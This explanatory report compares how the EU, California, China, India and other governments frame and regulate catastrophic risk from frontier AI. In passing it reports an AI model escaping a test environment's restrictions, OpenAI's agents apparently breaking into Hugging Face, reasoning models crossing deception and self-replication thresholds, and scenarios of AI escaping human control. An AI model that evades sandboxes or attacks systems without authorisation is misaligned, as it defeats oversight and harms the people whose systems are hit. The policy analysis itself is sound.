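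Signing the code is optional, but companies must obey the AI Act either way. A company that signs can use the code to show it complies with the law, and one that does not must show it in another way. Most of the large American developers signed. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The duties for new models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to know how firmly the Commission will use these powers.

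Europeans disagree about the law as well. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission to delay important parts of the law for two years because they feared falling behind. A few months earlier, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the law objected to a draft of the code because it made it optional to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

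The companies got part of what they wanted. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Despite the name, those rules concern particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and are separate from the rules on systemic risk. The Union began enforcing the systemic-risk rules, which apply to the most capable models, that same summer.

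### When a test is inconclusive

Suppose a company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and its tests can't show whether the model would help beginners make a biological weapon. The US federal government may invite the company to share the model before release, but no federal law requires the company to wait for a result. California requires the company to follow its published framework and disclose a summary of its assessment. The British government can ask for access. In the European Union, the company must assess and reduce the risk despite the gaps in its evidence, and the Commission can demand to see its reasoning.

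A voluntary promise can require as much caution as a legal duty. In May 2025, before the European duties applied, Anthropic added safeguards when it could not rule out a danger. But a company can withdraw a promise that becomes expensive to keep, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. A legal duty still binds a company that changes its mind, and the company cannot avoid it by arguing that the odds of harm are unknown.

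SB 53 is somewhere in between, since it requires a company to keep promises it wrote itself. This may encourage vague promises, because it is harder to show that a developer broke a promise to "consider appropriate measures" than a promise to stop if a model exceeds a set score on a particular test. The penalties also differ. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, while California's maximum would be $1 million per violation, or 0.002% of turnover. In California, the publicity would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

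A duty to assess risk does not supply the knowledge needed to assess it accurately. A regulator can check whether a company used competent testers, considered contrary evidence and followed its own rules, but it will find it much harder to check whether a risk estimate of 2% should have been 20%. A company might therefore satisfy the law with a long and careful assessment that is wrong about the danger. Regulators need specialists who can challenge such assessments, but AI companies can usually pay those specialists more.

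Voluntary arrangements also have advantages. A government can change them quickly, and intelligence agencies may be willing to use secret information in a classified test that they would not put in a regulator's file. But a company is less likely to cooperate when the result could do it serious harm.

The European power to withdraw a model is also limited because it applies only within the Union. An attacker elsewhere could still use the model against a European hospital, and an attacker in Europe could do the same if the developer had published the weights. Metreweli made the same point in Doha when she said that a model released anywhere can be a risk everywhere.

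## How China, India and other countries frame the risk, and what governments share

Chinese and Indian officials use much of the same language about hacking, weapons and loss of control as officials in Washington, London and Brussels. But they sometimes give these dangers less weight, and they list different ones alongside them.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) comes from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute. The table puts the lab and the Chinese government in separate columns because only the government can turn its views into rules.

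| | China's government | Shanghai AI Lab | India's government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of danger | Terrorists and criminals, foreign powers, AI that escapes control | What the most capable models can do, who uses them and where | Immature risk management and weak institutions |
| Harms that count | Harm to national security, political and social order, jobs and human survival | Severe harm to public health, national security or social stability | Severe failures; exclusion from the benefits of AI |
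| Response to uncertainty | Yearly revision of voluntary guidance | Warning lines, and a halt beyond a red line | Better evidence, gathered alongside innovation |
| Legal duties for frontier developers | Many on content; a compulsory standard for AI agents in draft | None | No general AI law |

### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

The Chinese government's most complete account of AI risk is its AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024 and updated each September since. A standards committee called TC260 publishes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator. Universities, laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0 (Sheehan and Singer, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025).

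No company has to follow the framework. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may use. But voluntary guidance can quickly become compulsory in China. Within four months of releasing version 1.0, TC260 drafted a list of the standards it would need, and some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect in 2025.

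Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers nearly 30 risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the three groups that TC260 has used since version 1.0: flaws in the technology, harm from its use, and wider effects on society. There is no separate group for catastrophes. In version 1.0, help with nuclear or biological weapons was in the same group as deepfake scams, and AI that escapes human control was in the same group as job losses and students who rely too much on AI.

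On weapons, version 2.0 has a lot in common with Western accounts. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes its warning that training data may include basic knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which extremists or terrorists could exploit. One proposed remedy is leaving sensitive material out of the training data. This would help only partly, because TC260 is also worried about systems that look up information while they answer, and these may find what their developers removed.

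Concern about loss of control goes back to version 1.0. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, describes a scenario in which future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first. TC260 says nobody can exclude this possibility. AI companies use similar words, but usually about a model they have tested, whereas TC260 is describing systems that do not exist yet. TC260's safeguards include emergency cut-offs and human authority over final decisions.

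TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) discusses AI that acts by itself more than earlier versions did. TC260 writes in the preface that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and that dangers in cyberspace are spreading to the physical world. It also wants people to watch whether self-improving AI will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

### Development, stability and chips

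In one sentence of its statement of principles, TC260 says both that development and safety deserve equal weight and that promoting AI innovation is the first priority. Chinese officials would probably see no contradiction. CAICT, a government research institute, presents safety in the preface to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) as something the AI industry needs to keep growing. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk, in both words and practice.

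The two researchers also found that controlling politically sensitive content had been the main reason for China's binding AI rules. A Chinese official who promises "safe" AI may therefore mean, among other things, a chatbot that does not criticise the Communist Party.

OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...* (2026), a South Korean commentary, compares version 3.0 with proposals in the US Congress. The Chinese list includes the catastrophes that worry Americans, but also threats to the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity. It also treats supply chain disruption caused by other countries' export controls as a risk inherent in AI, whereas Washington restricts sales of advanced chips partly to keep dangerous abilities from its rivals.

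### Rules for agents and open models

According to The Standard, Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as a powerful technology that the state can govern through standards and oversight. Rules from May 2026 require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The government is also drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, says it would be the world's first.

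OhmyNews likens version 3.0's advice on agents to personnel management. Each agent gets an identity and as few permissions as possible, a human approves its riskiest actions, and the operator cancels its credentials when retiring it. These measures make sense without agreement on the probability of disaster, since they would be useful in an office even if the worst an agent could do was delete the accounts.

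Testing is less advanced. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the state broadcaster website 央广网, CAC official Wang Zhiwei says that China still lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden flaws in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. A rule that developers must control their agents is hard to enforce without such tests.

Open-weight models are awkward for China because its companies lead in publishing them. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks, including the risk that criminals will train malicious versions. They found the remedy unsatisfying because TC260 only asked for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security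 Institute. But open models also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, it used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, because more restricted American models were less useful.

The Chinese government will sometimes hold back AI products. In 2023, companies delayed chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) finished its rules on generative AI. Holding back a frontier model during a race with the United States would be harder.

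### Shanghai AI Lab's yellow and red lines

Chinese researchers have worked out thresholds in more detail. In their framework, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI analyse each danger by the setting where people use a model, the source of the threat and the ability that makes the harm possible. For an extortion attack, these might be a model with internet access, a criminal gang and skill at finding software flaws.

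The framework then sets a red line at an outcome that nobody should accept and a yellow line at a specific scenario that could lead to it. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Beyond the red line, it must suspend development, deployment or both.

In July 2025 the laboratory reported results for 18 models, eight of them Chinese:

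| Area | Result |
|---|---|
| Hacking | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Deception; self-replication | Most were below the yellow line, but some reasoning models crossed it |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most crossed the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | The laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line |
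| Collusion between AI agents | No rating |

No model crossed a red line. The hacking result is now badly out of date, since models released in 2026 have taken over whole simulated networks. Even in 2025, newer models were scoring gradually worse on safety in hacking, persuasion and collusion. The sample also included some small, weak models, so the finding that no model crossed a red line is less surprising than a finding that most may have crossed one.

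The biology result is more interesting for comparing countries. Shanghai AI Lab tested whether models had dangerous knowledge, whether they refused to share it, and how well they diagnosed failed experiments. It said it would need detailed threat modelling before it could claim more. American companies reached similarly inconclusive answers that year, so on this point researchers in the two countries agreed about the evidence as well as the topic. Their work was not fully independent, because the Shanghai laboratory drew on American companies' safety frameworks and used the British institute's testing software for part of its study.

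### Chinese researchers on uncertainty

Other Chinese researchers disagree about how to treat severe but unlikely dangers. CAICT suggests ranking risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* explains that this method gives data leaks from chatbots medium priority and loss of control "medium-low" priority, because CAICT considers loss of control very severe but unlikely soon. CAICT still wants long-term monitoring.

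CAICT's ranking could differ from one based on expected harm. Suppose a leak has a 50% chance of doing 10 units of harm, and loss of control has a 0.1% chance of doing 100,000. The expected harm is 5 units for the leak and 100 for loss of control. CAICT's order may still be sensible if no one can do much yet about loss of control, but it relies on the monitoring to give enough warning.

In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, 翁 (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Chinese Communist Party's Central Party School, starts from the worst case and asks how to prevent an AI "Chernobyl". The paper recommends safety thresholds, worst-case planning and spare capacity in case something fails. This approach resembles the precautionary rules that Western scholars debate, and it has the same problem of deciding which worst cases are plausible.

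Some critics in China object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. 苏 and 贾 (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, argue that the comparison hides differences in how the technologies work and encourages people to see AI as a new Cold War between two powers, forgetting everyone else. Geopolitechs doubts that such academic debates have much effect on Chinese policy, so papers like this one should not be taken as the government's position.

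### India and the objection that catastrophe is a rich country's worry

In a foreword to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, supports testing models, setting thresholds for dangerous abilities and making "if-then" commitments. But he says that for India and the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), safety also depends on inclusion and on whether institutions are ready. He wants fair access to computing power and data, and "responsible openness" of models. He also wants governments to fill the gaps in the evidence while innovation continues.

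India's emphasis was also clear in the name of the meeting it hosted in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit. Britain had called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit, and France had called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has a similar emphasis. Its subtitle is "Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity", and reducing risks is one of its five areas of work, along with building skills and attracting investment.

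There is a reasonable argument for these priorities. AI use is still low in much of the Global South, and many people there could miss out on its benefits if rich countries restricted open models in the name of safety. Limiting access to vetted users can also exclude a good doctor or engineer because of where they live. And a country without a frontier developer has little influence over how the models are trained.

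However, people who do not use AI can still be harmed by an attack that it made easier. A pandemic does most harm where hospitals are short of staff and vaccines arrive last, and the disruption from a cyberattack lasts longest where nobody has a backup. Lee (2026) reports in *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* that an attacker used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 against nine Mexican government agencies. The attack exposed about 400 million tax, patient, electoral and other records between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker gave the AI tasks and let it work out the steps.

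The Mexican case shows that AI-assisted attacks already reach middle-income countries. It doesn't show that the attack would have failed without AI, or that these countries fare worse than rich ones, which would require comparing recovery times after similar attacks. Still, "institutional readiness" seems a good answer to both worries. Staff who can restore a tax office's computers are useful after any failure, and a country needs much the same staff to adopt AI well.

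Opinion within these countries also varies. *Why AI needs a new safety architecture* (2026), from the Indian publication Founding Fuel, presents a proposal for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, with shared definitions and minimum safeguards against cyber escalation, biological threats and loss of control. It argues that some of these disasters might leave no chance to learn from failure.

Surveys do not show a simple split between rich and poor countries either. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About half of Americans and 48% of Brazilians were more concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Because the question was about daily life, the answers are weak evidence of how people view catastrophic risk.

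South Korea takes another approach in its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026 and concentrates on ten "high-impact" areas, such as energy, health care, hiring and lending. According to OhmyNews, South Korea focuses on where people use AI, the United States on how powerful a model is, and China on what AI does. This is one commentator's reading, made without a systematic method for coding the documents, and it oversimplifies the differences. Version 2.0 of the Chinese framework considers versions of all three factors, since it grades risks by a system's level of intelligence, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

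### Bletchley and the scientific panels

The 2023 Bletchley Declaration is the closest governments have come to a common official text on catastrophic AI risk. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, signed it, as did the European Union. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns. They did not say how many deaths would make a harm catastrophic, or agree on any circumstances in which a developer must stop work on a model.

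The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, nominated experts to its advisory panel. The United States is not on the published list for the 2026 edition, though many researchers at American universities and several American companies helped to write or review the report. No leading Chinese developer, such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, is among the industry reviewers.

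The panel gave only technical feedback, and the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. The report is evidence that specialists from many countries could work from one description of the risks, which is useful when deep uncertainty includes disagreement about how a system works. But a government can nominate an expert without accepting or acting on any of the report's findings.

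The United Nations has created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United States voted against appointing its members. China wants the United Nations to play the main role in governing AI, and its foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said in September 2026 that no country or company could find effective solutions alone (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). The two governments therefore disagree about who should assess the evidence, as well as what to do about it.

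Scientists have found it easier to agree on a research programme. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has sections on testing systems, predicting their effects on society, assessing the risk of losing control and carrying out tests securely. People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is can share these priorities because they all need better measurements.

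### One dialogue with two names

China and the United States have also started to talk directly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that one of China's seven most senior officials warned against unrestrained competition in AI at Davos in January 2025. After President Xi Jinping met Trump in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange to follow by November.

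The United States called its AI dialogue with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both governments had agreed on the term, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term. But its own statement the next day referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

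The difference in names may be mostly about presentation, but it could also affect the agenda. A dialogue on superintelligence would tend to focus on very capable future systems, while one on AI could include chips, open models and aid for poorer countries. The Chinese name also allows for complaints about export controls. The American name suits a president who has just set up a "Super Intelligence Force".

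The incident channel could be useful under either name. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing would have less reason to retaliate if Washington could quickly tell it that nobody had ordered the attack. But Washington would first have to know that the agent was responsible. In July, OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Nuclear hotlines don't usually have this problem, because a government normally knows whether it has launched a missile.

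### Five cases that test the agreement

Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ in how they frame and rank them. His own list of frontier risks, in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), begins with the use of AI for cyberattacks and dangerous pathogens, as many Western lists do. Agreement between governments is harder to establish. One way to test it is to ask whether they would class the same events as dangers. Judging from their policies and statements, they would probably answer as follows:

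| Case | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses a chatbot to plan a biological attack | Danger | Danger |
| An AI agent attacks a foreign hospital without orders | Danger | Danger |
| A spy agency uses AI to get into a rival's power grid | Danger if China does it | Danger if the United States does it |
| A chatbot spreads claims that the government forbids | Mostly a matter of free speech | Danger |
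| A country cannot buy advanced chips | Often the intended result | Danger |

The two governments' agreement on biological risk seems fairly genuine when the threat is terrorists. Neither government would gain from an epidemic that could reach its own population, and both describe the same route from a model's knowledge to a weapon. Their agreement is less certain when the threat is states, because each government could support a ban on "misuse" and still regard its own research on dangerous viruses as defence.

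The wording that governments share on cyberattacks hides a conflict. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. In the same month, Lee reports, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used swarms of AI agents against about 50 organisations and found more than a dozen previously unknown flaws in network equipment. Both sides can sincerely condemn AI-assisted hacking while each has mainly the other's attacks in mind. An agreement not to launch cyberattacks on hospitals would commit them to more than another statement of concern about cybersecurity, and would be easier to check.

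Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of "loss of control". The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the difficulty, because it can mean either "safety" or "security". The CISS researchers distinguish a system that stops working as people intended from people who lose the ability to direct it. An agent that deletes the wrong files but obeys the off switch would count only in the first sense. Before the two governments use their incident channel, they will need to decide whether to report cases like this.
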